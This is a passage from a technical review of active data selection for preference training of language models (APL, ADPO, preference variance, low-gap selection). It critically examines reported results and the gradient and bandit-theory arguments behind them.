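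In a small example, the pool has four invented Reddit posts, with two sampled summaries per post instead of eight. The developer will keep two posts after the first stage and can label only one pair.

| Post | Tokens per summary | Negative log-probability of the two samples | Entropy estimate | Margin of its pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy neighbour | 20 | 22, 26 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Job offer | 40 | 34, 38 | 36 | 1.0 |
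| Broken laptop | 10 | 13, 17 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Wedding guests | 50 | 37, 43 | 40 | 0.2 |

The first stage keeps the wedding post and the job offer, which have the highest entropy. The model then writes a pair of summaries for each. For the job offer, training has raised the first summary's log-probability by 3 relative to the reference policy and lowered the second's by 2. With beta at 0.2, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −0.4, and the margin is 1.0. For the wedding post, the log-probabilities have risen by 1.5 and 0.5, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.2. The developer sends the job offer's pair to the annotator because its margin is larger.

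The hybrid would never compute the other two margins, but they show how differently the rules can choose. Selecting by entropy alone would pick the wedding post, where the implicit reward barely separates the two summaries. The noisy neighbour post, which the hybrid discarded before generating a pair of summaries for it, would be the choice under certainty alone.

Dividing by length changes the result again. The entropies per token are 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.8, which exactly reverses the order. The laptop and neighbour posts now pass the first stage, and the neighbour post goes to the annotator. Sampling error could also affect the result, because the two estimates that passed the first stage before dividing by length differ by only 4, about as much as the two samples for a single post.

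### The tests on film reviews and Reddit posts

Muldrew and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. For IMDB, a set of film reviews, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, already trained on IMDB text, receives the first 8 to 16 tokens of a review and must complete it with a positive opinion. (They describe the model as having 12 layers, which fits a much smaller GPT-2, but the checkpoint they link to is the large one.) For TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarizes posts of 200 to 1,000 characters.

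The researchers used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the annotator. For film reviews, they asked it to look for the most positive sentiment, along with correct grammar, consistency and no repetition. For summaries, they asked it which one better covered the important points without irrelevant detail. GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison and then choose a winner, even if neither response was good. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses to limit any bias towards the first or second.

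Each round added 128 labels and retrained the initial model on all the labels collected so far, making 50 passes over them on IMDB or 70 on TL;DR. Restarting every round increases the total training compute. With mini-batches of 64, the four TL;DR rounds take 1,400 gradient steps in total, while training once on 512 randomly chosen labels would take 560, the same as the last round alone.

GPT-4 also judged the results, using 1,024 test prompts per evaluation. For IMDB, it compared the trained model's completions with the initial model's, so a win rate of 0.50 would mean no improvement. For TL;DR, it compared the model's summaries with ones written by people, so 0.50 would mean that GPT-4 judged them equally good overall. The researchers repeated the procedure with nine random seeds. The table gives mean win rates, with standard errors, for random selection and the two rules that they report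 as beating it.

| Task | Labels | Random | Certainty | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 0.67 ± 0.012 | 0.68 ± 0.003 | 0.68 ± 0.004 |
| IMDB | 256 | 0.76 ± 0.008 | 0.82 ± 0.005 | 0.81 ± 0.007 |
| IMDB | 512 | 0.84 ± 0.004 | 0.87 ± 0.007 | 0.89 ± 0.006 |
| IMDB | 768 | 0.88 ± 0.004 | 0.90 ± 0.004 | 0.92 ± 0.005 |
| TL;DR | 128 | 0.51 ± 0.008 | 0.52 ± 0.012 | 0.53 ± 0.006 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 0.55 ± 0.010 | 0.56 ± 0.012 | 0.55 ± 0.010 |
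| TL;DR | 384 | 0.55 ± 0.009 | 0.58 ± 0.010 | 0.59 ± 0.007 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 0.56 ± 0.012 | 0.60 ± 0.009 | 0.59 ± 0.010 |

In the rows for 128 labels, certainty leads by one point on both tasks. That lead can only be chance, because every margin was zero when the pairs were selected by certainty, which left no basis for choosing between them. One-point differences elsewhere in the table are no more reliable.

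### Better models or fewer labels

Certainty's largest gain over random selection at an equal number of labels comes on IMDB with 256 labels, where it reaches 0.82 compared with 0.76. That gap is more than six times its standard error. It narrows to three points at 512 labels and two at 768, perhaps because all the selection rules are approaching the highest possible score. On TL;DR, the advantage grows with the number of labels, from one point at 256 to three at 384 and four at 512. The last gap is a little under three times its standard error, so the evidence is weaker than on IMDB. Because the two tasks show opposite trends, we can't predict from these results what would happen with several thousand labels.

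A developer may care more about reaching a given quality with fewer labels. On TL;DR, certainty has a win rate of 0.58 with 384 labels, a quarter fewer than the 512 with which random selection reaches 0.56. Certainty had already reached 0.56 with 256 labels, but random selection was at 0.55 with the same number and gained only 0.01 from the next 256. When the baseline improves this slowly, a one-point difference in win rate can look like a very large saving in labels.

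IMDB gives a steadier comparison because the random-selection baseline keeps improving with more labels. Certainty selection reaches 0.82 with 256 labels, while random selection needs about 450, interpolating linearly between its results at 256 and 512. The saving is less clear with more labels. With 512 labels, the hybrid scores 0.89 and certainty alone scores 0.87, while random selection scores 0.88 with 768.

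These savings amount to one or two hundred judgements per training run, but the developer must retrain the model several times and generate thousands of responses that no annotator will see.

### What entropy contributed

Muldrew and colleagues also tested entropy alone, but they credit only certainty and the hybrid with outperforming random selection. In the hybrid's first batch, all margins were zero, so its second stage could only choose arbitrarily among the high-entropy prompts. The results at 128 labels therefore show the effect of entropy without certainty. At that point, the hybrid led random selection by only one point on IMDB and two on TL;DR.

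In later rounds, adding entropy to certainty helped on only one task. On IMDB, the hybrid was one point behind certainty at 256 labels and two points ahead at both 512 and 768. On TL;DR, it was one point behind, then one ahead, then one behind. Muldrew and colleagues present the two scores as complementary, but on IMDB the hybrid gained at most two points over certainty while generating about 33 times as many responses per round.

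Completion length may explain why entropy helped only on IMDB. Some of the IMDB completions printed in the paper break off mid-sentence, which suggests that generation stopped at a fixed limit. If most completions were about the same length, prompts could not get higher entropy scores just because their responses were longer. On TL;DR, the model ends each summary itself, so the score would partly rank posts by summary length. This is a guess, but rerunning the hybrid on TL;DR with entropy per token would test it.

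### The search for confident mistakes

The argument for selecting pairs with large margins depends on the implicit reward ranking some of them confidently but wrongly. After the experiments, Muldrew and colleagues checked whether selecting by certainty had found any such pairs. They converted each selected pair's margin into a Bradley-Terry probability and compared the prediction with GPT-4's judgment. They then plotted histograms of right and wrong predictions, combining the batches from all nine seeds.

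The randomly selected pairs were spread fairly evenly over the range of probabilities. The batches chosen by certainty contained many confident errors, as the researchers had hoped. So the implicit reward made these errors on fresh responses, and ranking by margin sent them to the annotator.

The histograms are weaker evidence that these mistakes caused the higher win rates. A rule that picks the largest margins will always fill its batches with confident predictions, both right and wrong. For the explanation to hold, the wrong ones have to be frequent enough to make up for the labels that only confirm what the model had already learned. To test this directly, a researcher could replace the confidently wrong pairs in each batch with random ones and see whether the advantage disappears.

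### Training without restarts

Restarting from the initial model every round becomes impractical with much larger models. Muldrew and colleagues therefore also tried an online variant of APL on IMDB. It keeps the current parameters and takes a single gradient step on the newest batch, so training takes far less compute and does not reuse older labels.

Active Preference Learning reports that certainty did significantly better than random selection over three seeds, so certainty's advantage on IMDB doesn't depend on the restarts. Three seeds on the easier of the two tasks are weak evidence for anything broader, and the paper presents the result as provisional. It predicts that smaller batches with more frequent updates would favour active selection further, because each choice would use margins from a more recently updated model.

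### Limits of the 2024 results

Both models had fewer than a billion parameters, and both tasks were narrow. Preferring positive film reviews involves one main criterion, which a model can learn quickly. On IMDB, even random selection reached a win rate of 0.88 with 768 labels, the largest budget in the study. A general assistant has to learn what people want across many subjects, such as code, medical explanations and jokes. A batch of 128 pairs with large margins might cover only a few of those subjects, which could hardly be a problem in a pool of only film reviews.

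GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the models trained on them, so the win rates measure how well each model learned to produce outputs that GPT-4 prefers. Muldrew and colleagues defend this choice with evidence from Rafailov and colleagues that GPT-4 agrees with people about summaries roughly as often as people agree with each other. That supports using GPT-4 as an annotator, but it could still have biases that people lack.

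Random selection used the same annotator and judge, so those habits would favour APL only if the model learned them faster from the pairs APL selected. In the paper's two printed examples of GPT-4 comparing Reddit summaries, GPT-4 prefers the more detailed summary and gives the detail as a reason. Large margins tend to favour long responses, so with selection by certainty the model might have learned to write fuller summaries sooner, whether or not human readers would have wanted them. A second judge that had supplied no labels would have helped to settle this. When Oh and colleagues retested the hybrid rule in 2026 with newer models and several judges, they found little or no gain over random selection.

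## Should labels go to pairs the model is sure of or unsure of?

APL labels pairs with large implicit margins. Active direct preference optimization (ADPO), which Ji, He and Gu (2025) present in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, labels only pairs with small margins and trains on the model's own guesses for the rest. Both papers report better results than ordinary DPO from the same number of labels or fewer. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, however, labelling large margins and labelling small ones gave almost identical benchmark scores, and ADPO scored higher only when it also trained on the model's guesses.

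### How ADPO decides which pairs to label

ADPO works through a dataset in which every prompt already has two responses. Like APL, it scores each pair by the implicit margin, which Ji and colleagues write as $C_\theta$ and call the model's confidence.

The developer fixes a threshold $\gamma$ before training. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Take the next batch of prompts with their response pairs.
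2. Compute each pair's margin with the current model.
3. If the margin is at or below $\gamma$, ask the annotator which response is better.
4. If the margin is above $\gamma$, record the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner. This guess is a pseudo-label.
5. Take one gradient step on the whole batch.

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with some labels replaced. Let $o$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if the annotator prefers the second. ADPO trains on

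$$o_\theta = \begin{cases} o & \text{if } C_\theta \le \gamma \\ \mathrm{sign}\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big) & \text{if } C_\theta > \gamma \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(o_\theta \cdot \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)$$

DPO already computes the margin for its loss, so the rule adds almost no computing time. Unlike APL, ADPO also doesn't retrain from scratch or discard thousands of responses.

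In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1.3 gives the model's preferred response a 79% chance of winning. A pair with a margin of 0.4 (a 60% chance) therefore goes to the annotator, while a pair with a margin of 2 (an 88% chance) gets a pseudo-label.

Since every margin starts at zero, ADPO has every pair labeled at first and then fewer as the margins grow. The published counts imply about 64 pairs per step, which would mean the first 100 of roughly 970 steps used almost a third of all the labels. The threshold controls the number of labels only indirectly, so a developer with a fixed limit on labels cannot tell in advance when training will reach it.

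The annotator also has to label pairs between gradient steps. Ji and colleagues avoided this by using datasets that already had labels and revealing each label only when the rule selected that pair. They concede that with human labellers, labelling during training could be slower than collecting all the labels at once.

ADPO is based on a theoretical algorithm, APPO, whose uncertainty measure shrinks as the learner sees similar comparisons. ADPO instead treats a small margin as a sign of uncertainty. If two responses are equally good, their margin should stay near zero however many similar pairs the annotator has judged, so ADPO will keep requesting labels for such pairs. Ji and colleagues state that their analysis of APPO does not carry over directly to ADPO.

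### Results with two 7-billion-parameter models

Ji and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models that had not yet had preference training. They trained Zephyr-Beta, which is based on Mistral-7B, on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and Zephyr-Gemma, which is based on Gemma-7B, on 6,751 pairs from a smaller mixture, dpo-mix-7k. The comparison includes APL, DPO on all the labels, and AE-Borda-DPO, the dropout-based method of Mehta and colleagues.

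The benchmark average in the table covers ARC (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). GPT-4 models judged the answers on the other two tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and the AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Method | Labels | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
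|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57% |
| Zephyr-Beta | APL | 30,000 | 62.89 | 6.80 | 10.08% |
| Zephyr-Beta | AE-Borda-DPO | 28,000 | 63.28 | 6.64 | 11.89% |
| Zephyr-Beta | ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67% |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO, all labels | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 | 3.68% |
| Zephyr-Gemma | APL | 3,456 | 65.01 | 6.10 | 2.71% |
| Zephyr-Gemma | AE-Borda-DPO | 4,219 | 66.04 | 5.96 | 3.54% |
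| Zephyr-Gemma | ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 | 3.81% |

With Zephyr-Beta, ADPO used about a quarter of the labels and beat full DPO by three points on the benchmark average. Most of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 52.25 and DPO scored 45.15. ADPO led by only about a point on each of ARC and HellaSwag. It scored slightly below full DPO on both tests of open-ended answers.

With Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO used just over half the labels and had the highest benchmark average and MT-Bench score. The AlpacaEval scores for this model are hard to interpret. Its answers were about five times as long as Zephyr-Beta's, and no method reached a length-controlled win rate of 4%. Ji and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 15.85% for ADPO in their text, but their table lists that figure as the win rate without length control.

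The table has no row for random selection with 16,000 labels, the baseline we would most want to see. But Ji and colleagues plot DPO's scores during training. The curve for Zephyr-Beta flattens after about 30,000 labels on ARC, 20,000 on TruthfulQA and 15,000 on HellaSwag, so many of the later labels added little.

An earlier version of the paper, Ji, He and Gu (2024), gives exact figures for a similar comparison. A DPO checkpoint trained on about 35,700 labels averaged 58.60 over six benchmarks, and DPO trained on all 62,000 averaged 58.66. DPO had not ranked the pairs by usefulness, so the checkpoint had seen a roughly random selection of a little over half the data. Matching full DPO with half the labels was therefore easy on this dataset. ADPO averaged 59.01 with 32,000 labels, 0.4 points more than the checkpoint.

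The 2024 version also used three benchmarks that the 2025 comparison omits: GSM8K (school mathematics), Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). ADPO scored lower than full DPO on all three and higher on the three that the 2025 comparison kept. The 2024 version's formula for the labels also has the inequality reversed. Implemented as written, it would send the pairs with large margins to the annotator, which contradicts the accompanying text and the reported label counts.

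### How much the pseudo-labels contribute

To separate the effect of selecting small-margin pairs from the effect of pseudo-labels, Ji and colleagues ran a variant of ADPO that ignores pairs above the threshold. It used 34,000 labels and averaged 62.90, compared with 62.80 for full DPO and 65.88 for ADPO. Selection alone saved labels but did not produce a better model.

APL scored 62.89 with 30,000 labels. So on these three benchmarks, labels for small-margin and large-margin pairs were about equally useful. The comparison does not fully reproduce APL, because APL normally has the current model write new responses and a pre-labelled dataset has no labels for them. Each score also appears to come from a single training run, and a gap of 0.01 points would be negligible anyway.

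The ablation doesn't test labeling randomly chosen pairs and using pseudo-labels for the others. If that did as well as ADPO, the benefit would come from training on the model's guesses rather than from choosing pairs by margin.

Ji and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.2 to 4.0, which raised the number of labels from 3,200 to 58,000. The average score was 65.58 at a threshold of 1.0 (13,000 labels), 65.88 at 1.3 (16,000 labels) and 65.67 at 1.5 (21,000 labels). Fewer than 6,000 labels were enough to match full DPO. At a threshold of 4.0, almost every pair goes to the annotator and the scores approach DPO's. A badly chosen threshold therefore seems to do fairly little harm on these benchmarks. Ji and colleagues suggest searching for a good value on a small portion of the data, although in a real project each trial would use up labels too.

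### When the model trains on its own mistakes

A pseudo-label can only reinforce the preferences the model already has. If the model has learned to favor longer answers even when they are no better, it will label the longer answer as preferred in pairs it is confident about, train on those labels and become more confident.

Ji and colleagues counted how often this happened, using the labels already in their datasets. By step 950, ADPO had assigned 43,904 pseudo-labels to Zephyr-Beta's training pairs, and 33,488 of them, or 76%, agreed with the dataset. (They confuse this figure with the error rate in their table's caption.) The other 10,416 were wrong, about one in six of all the pairs the model trained on.

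They consider the pseudo-labels reliable enough at an average accuracy of 76%, but the implicit reward was overconfident on these pairs, which ADPO did not send to the annotator. Every pair had a margin above 1.3, so the Bradley-Terry model gave each guess at least a 79% chance of being right, and many guesses a higher one. The guesses also got worse during training. About 85% of those made between steps 50 and 100 were right, but only about 75% of those made after step 300.

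A little arithmetic, which is not in Ji and colleagues' paper, shows what overconfidence does here. Suppose the model gives its favourite response a probability $p$ of winning and annotators choose that response with frequency $q$. A pseudo-label always pushes the margin up, with a weight of $1-p$. A real label pushes it up by the same amount if the annotator agrees and down with a weight of $p$ if not. The average push from real labels is

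$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

With $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.76, real labels would push the margin down by 0.14 on average, correcting the model's overconfidence, while pseudo-labels push it up by 0.10 and make the overconfidence worse. If the model is well calibrated, so that $q$ equals $p$, real labels leave the margin unchanged on average, and ADPO loses less by not collecting them.

The small weights limit the damage from each mistake. At a threshold of 1.3, no pseudo-label can have a weight above 0.21. But the model's errors are probably not independent, whereas an annotator's occasional slips might be. The model will tend to make the same wrong guess on similar pairs, and the small effects on training add up.

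The 2024 version contains a warning of this kind. In that experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-Beta with a cheaper method that updates only a small set of added parameters. A lower threshold meant fewer real labels and more pseudo-labels:

| Threshold | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.56 | 24.41 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
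| 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 |
| Full DPO | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| Before preference training | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 |

As the share of pseudo-labels rose, the model's mathematics score fell steadily while its TruthfulQA score improved. The lowest threshold did the most harm to mathematics, leaving the model seven points worse on GSM8K than before any preference training. A developer who chose the threshold by TruthfulQA alone would have picked this one. Ji and colleagues suspect overfitting and point to unstable training curves.

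### The gradient argument for large margins

Muldrew and colleagues base their preference for large margins on the DPO gradient. For one labelled pair, gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\, w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $w$, the pair's weight, is the probability that the model had given to the losing response. Confident errors therefore produce the largest updates, and APL selects pairs with large margins because they may be such errors.

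Since the developer has to choose pairs before seeing any verdicts, what matters for selection is the expected weight. Neither Muldrew and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues calculate it, but it follows directly from the definition of $w$. With $p$ and $q$ as before, the weight is $1-p$ if the annotator agrees and $p$ if the annotator disagrees, so on average it is

$$\mathbb{E}(w) = q(1-p) + (1-q)p = p + q - 2pq$$

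For a pair with a margin of zero, $p$ is 0.5 and the expected weight is 0.5, whatever the annotator thinks. To compare the two, we can rewrite the expression as

$$\mathbb{E}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Since $p$ is above one half for the model's favourite, the expected weight exceeds the 0.5 of a zero-margin pair only if $q$ is below one half. For pairs on which the model gives its favourite a 90% chance, the expected weight is 0.18 if annotators agree with the model 90% of the time. If they agree 60% of the time, the model is badly overconfident, but the weight is still only 0.42. At 30% agreement, it rises to 0.66.

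Large-margin selection therefore has to find more confident errors than confident correct predictions. Finding some errors, as it did in APL's batches, is not enough. In Ji and colleagues' counts, the implicit reward was right on 76% of its confident pairs, which implies an expected weight of at most about 0.35. Confident errors were not most common early in training either, except in the first 50 steps, when only 24 pairs had passed the threshold.

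In special cases, the implicit reward can rank most pairs incorrectly. In Razin and colleagues' controlled test, it ranked only about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly. If a model were 90% confident in its rankings of such pairs, their expected weight would be 0.88. A developer whose pool contained many of them would do well to label the pairs with large margins.

The expected weight is also incomplete because it measures the size of each update but not its direction. The average push, $q-p$, is more informative. When a tie has a margin of zero, every label has a weight of 0.5, but half the labels push one way and half the other, so the average push is zero. For a pair with $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.6, it is −0.3, a consistent correction. If most small-margin pairs are ties, labelling large-margin pairs can teach the model more, even though its favourite usually wins. Muldrew and colleagues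 don't make this argument, but it is a better defence of their rule than the weight alone.

### Pairs of responses that barely differ

The gradient multiplies the weight by the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. If the responses are identical, this difference is zero, so the label does not change the model even though the weight is 0.5. A label for two answers that differ only by a comma is almost as useless. Such pairs have margins near zero, so ADPO will send them to the annotator.

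Comparing pairs fairly means multiplying the weight by the size of the difference between the two gradients. With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.9, a large-margin pair has a weight of 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a zero-margin pair, so its gradient difference would have to be 2.8 times as large to give the same expected update size. With $q$ at 0.76, it would have to be 1.7 times as large. Ratios of that size seem plausible when a pair contrasts a full answer with a refusal, though neither paper measures them.

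Large margins do tend to go with large gradient differences. If the parameters have changed only a little since the start of training, by $\Delta\theta$, the margin is approximately

$$\beta\,\Big|\big\langle \Delta\theta,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big\rangle\Big|$$

This product is large when the responses differ a lot in ways that training has already affected. It is near zero when they hardly differ, and also when they differ a lot in ways that training has not yet affected. Pairs of this second kind may be the most valuable in the pool, but the margin cannot be used to distinguish them from near-duplicates. Criteria based on gradients or Fisher information measure the difference between the responses directly.

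### Preference variance

Whole prompts can also be selected by how much their responses differ. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that some prompts produce responses that barely differ. For example, a model gives minor variations of the same answer when asked whether it is an AI assistant, but it may refuse one time and comply the next when asked how to hack a computer.

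They define the preference variance of a prompt as the variance of the predicted preference over pairs of responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,y_j \sim \pi_\theta}\Big(\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)\Big)$$

Each pair can come up in either order, so the average prediction is always 0.5, and the variance measures how far predictions typically lie from an even split. The variance is zero if the model predicts an even split for every pair. If the model gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred in every pair, the variance is 0.16, and the upper limit is 0.25. A high variance therefore requires large margins, so this rule is closer to APL than to ADPO.

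The main theorem bounds the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\| \le C(x,\theta)\cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

The factor $C$ depends on beta, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. In the proof, Guo and colleagues separate response pairs with predictions near 50% from the others. They bound the contribution of the near-even pairs by how far their predictions are from 50%, and use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the share of the other pairs. Balancing the two bounds gives the cube root.

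As stated, the theorem cannot be right at the first step of DPO. Every implicit reward is zero then, so every preference variance is also zero, and the bound would make every gradient zero. Yet each labelled pair has a weight of 0.5 at that step, and training does begin. The bound would make sense if the winner and loser were interchangeable draws from the policy, because the updates from near-even pairs would then cancel out, but they are not interchangeable once an annotator has chosen between them.

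In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate the variance once, from five responses per prompt scored by a separate reward model, rather than from the implicit reward, which changes during training. A second theorem covers this version by adding error terms under the cube root. One term is twice the largest disagreement between the implicit reward and the separate reward on any response. If the two rewards differ by 0.5 on one response and by less on the rest, this term is 1, four times the largest possible variance. With no other errors, the bound for a prompt with maximum variance would then be only 8% higher than the bound for one with no variance. Also, because this is only an upper bound, high-variance prompts could still have small gradients.

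The experiments are better evidence than the theory. Guo and colleagues trained each of two models separately on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
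| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Choosing high-variance prompts beat choosing prompts at random by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The same reward model also supplied the labels, with its highest-scoring response as the winner and its lowest-scoring response as the loser. High-variance prompts therefore tended to get pairs with a clear winner, and cleaner labels may explain part of the gain. Guo and colleagues also report that the training loss fell fastest on the high-variance half, but we would expect that from pairs that are easy to tell apart.

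They then compared choosing prompts by preference variance with choosing them by the largest reward gap between any two responses, a rule more like APL's. Choosing high-variance prompts gave a higher length-controlled win rate in all six combinations of dataset and reward model, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In two of the six, the prompts with the largest gaps did worse than those with the lowest variance. The gap between a prompt's two most extreme responses therefore seems to be a poor measure of how useful the prompt is for training.

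Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original labels. Llama reached 34.3% when trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance, compared with 32.5% when trained on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues call the labels human annotations, although they come from automated scoring. The selection did not depend on the labels, so a developer could have made it before buying any. The experiment did not include a random 10% of prompts for comparison.

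### Small gaps on pairs that already have labels

The importance of a random subset is plain from the results of Qi and colleagues, who select preference data by small implicit reward gaps. At first sight their method supports ADPO's side of the dispute. But they start from datasets in which every pair already has a label, and they use that label to calculate the gap:

$$\Delta = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

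The gap is positive if the scoring model agrees with the annotator and negative if it disagrees. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, lowest first. If three pairs have gaps of −2, 0.1 and 2, ADPO would label the pair at 0.1. APL would give −2 and 2 the same priority, since the size of the gap doesn't show which pair the model got wrong. Qi and colleagues' method would take −2 first, which is the kind of confident error APL is meant to find.

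Their gradient argument covers only gaps of zero or more, where the weight is largest at zero. The weight keeps rising towards 1 as the gap falls below zero, and their ranking puts pairs with negative gaps first. They keep 10% of each dataset, so if the scoring model ranks more than 10% of pairs opposite to the labels, every pair they keep is a misranked one. That seems likely, because the implicit rewards Lin and colleagues tested misranked about 23% of pairs even on familiar data.

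Qi and colleagues used the selected tenth to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Again the table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Dataset | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

Training on the selected tenth of the pairs scored about one point higher than training on a random tenth on every dataset. But a random tenth came within 1.3 points of the full dataset on all four and beat it on Skywork, so most of the apparent reduction in the pairs needed did not depend on selection. A rival method, SDPO, selects pairs on which the policy has a large margin and the reward model is fairly certain. It did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. Pairs that the model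 already ranks correctly and confidently seem to be poor training data.

Keeping only the pairs with the very lowest gaps can reduce accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on parts of SHP, a collection of 385,000 human preferences. Accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest-gap 5% of pairs, 70.6% with the lowest 10% and 70.1% with the full dataset. Five percent of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The pairs with the most negative gaps may include many wrong labels, where the response marked as rejected is actually the better one and the model correctly favours it.

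The method saves training time. On Skywork, scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 for training on every pair. It doesn't save labelling costs, because it cannot rank a pair until someone has judged it. The results show that pairs the model gets confidently wrong can be valuable once a developer has found them, but not that buying labels for pairs with large margins is an economical way to find them.

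### When each rule should win

Labelling small-margin pairs should work better than labelling large-margin ones when the model's confident predictions are mostly right and its uncertain ones come from a lack of data. Annotators then agree on the small-margin pairs, and each label gives the model information it lacks. The two responses also have to differ in substance, so a developer should remove near-duplicates first. Factual questions with consistent annotators meet these conditions better than requests for jokes.

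Labeling large-margin pairs is better when the model's confident predictions are wrong more often than right, as they may be on wording that its training data did not cover. It can also be better at lower error rates if the responses in most small-margin pairs are equally good or nearly identical. Noisy annotators strengthen the case for large-margin pairs only up to a point, since a label that contradicts the model may be the annotator's mistake.

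A developer can find out which situation applies by labelling a few hundred randomly drawn pairs and grouping them by margin. In the large-margin group, the share of labels that agree with the model estimates $q$, and the average predicted probability gives $p$. If $q$ is below one half, the developer should have more of these pairs labelled. If $q$ is between one half and $p$, the model is overconfident, and adding pseudo-labels would make it more so. In the small-margin group, the developer should have several annotators judge the same pairs. These pairs are worth labelling if the annotators agree with one another, but not if they split evenly.

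## What does the contextual dueling-bandit formulation guarantee?

The arguments for large and small margins are both heuristic, and neither gives a bound on how good the trained model will be after a given number of labels. Several groups have proved such bounds by treating preference labelling as a contextual dueling bandit, a standard problem in learning theory. They show that choosing prompts at random can leave a model badly wrong on a rare kind of prompt, and that with careful selection the worst error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. The proofs need conditions that DPO on a language model does not meet, so they are mainly useful for suggesting what an acquisition function should measure.

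### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the outcome of that choice. In the dueling version, it chooses two actions and sees only which one won. The contextual version adds a context that changes each round and affects which action is best. In preference labelling, the prompt is the context, the responses are the actions, and the annotator's verdict is the outcome of the duel.

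Mehta and colleagues write the chance that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ as

$$f(x,y,y') = \rho\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

The link function $\rho$ turns a reward difference into a probability. When $\rho$ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Each verdict is a separate random draw, so the theory allows for label noise.

In most bandit problems, the contexts arrive on their own, as users' questions do. A developer with a pool of prompts can choose which prompts to use as contexts, as well as which responses to compare, and this makes the problem an active one.

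### Regret, suboptimality gap and query complexity

Cumulative regret adds up what the learner loses while it is still learning. Ji and colleagues define it over $T$ rounds as

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{y} r(x_t,y) - r(x_t,y_t^1)\Big)$$

where $y_t^1$ is the first response in round $t$. They ignore the second response on the grounds that a user who sees both will take the better one. Other definitions differ, and the choice affects the result. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, distinguish average regret, which compares the best response with the mean of the two shown, from weak regret, which compares it with the better of the two. If the best response has a reward of 2 and the learner shows it beside one with a reward of 0, the average regret is 1 and the weak regret is zero.

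The suboptimality gap concerns only the policy that comes out at the end:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi) = \max_{x}\Big(\max_{y} r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\Big)$$

The suboptimality gap is the reward that the final policy loses on its worst prompt. Query complexity is the number of pairs the learner sends to the annotator, which can be much smaller than the number of rounds if the learner leaves some pairs unlabeled.

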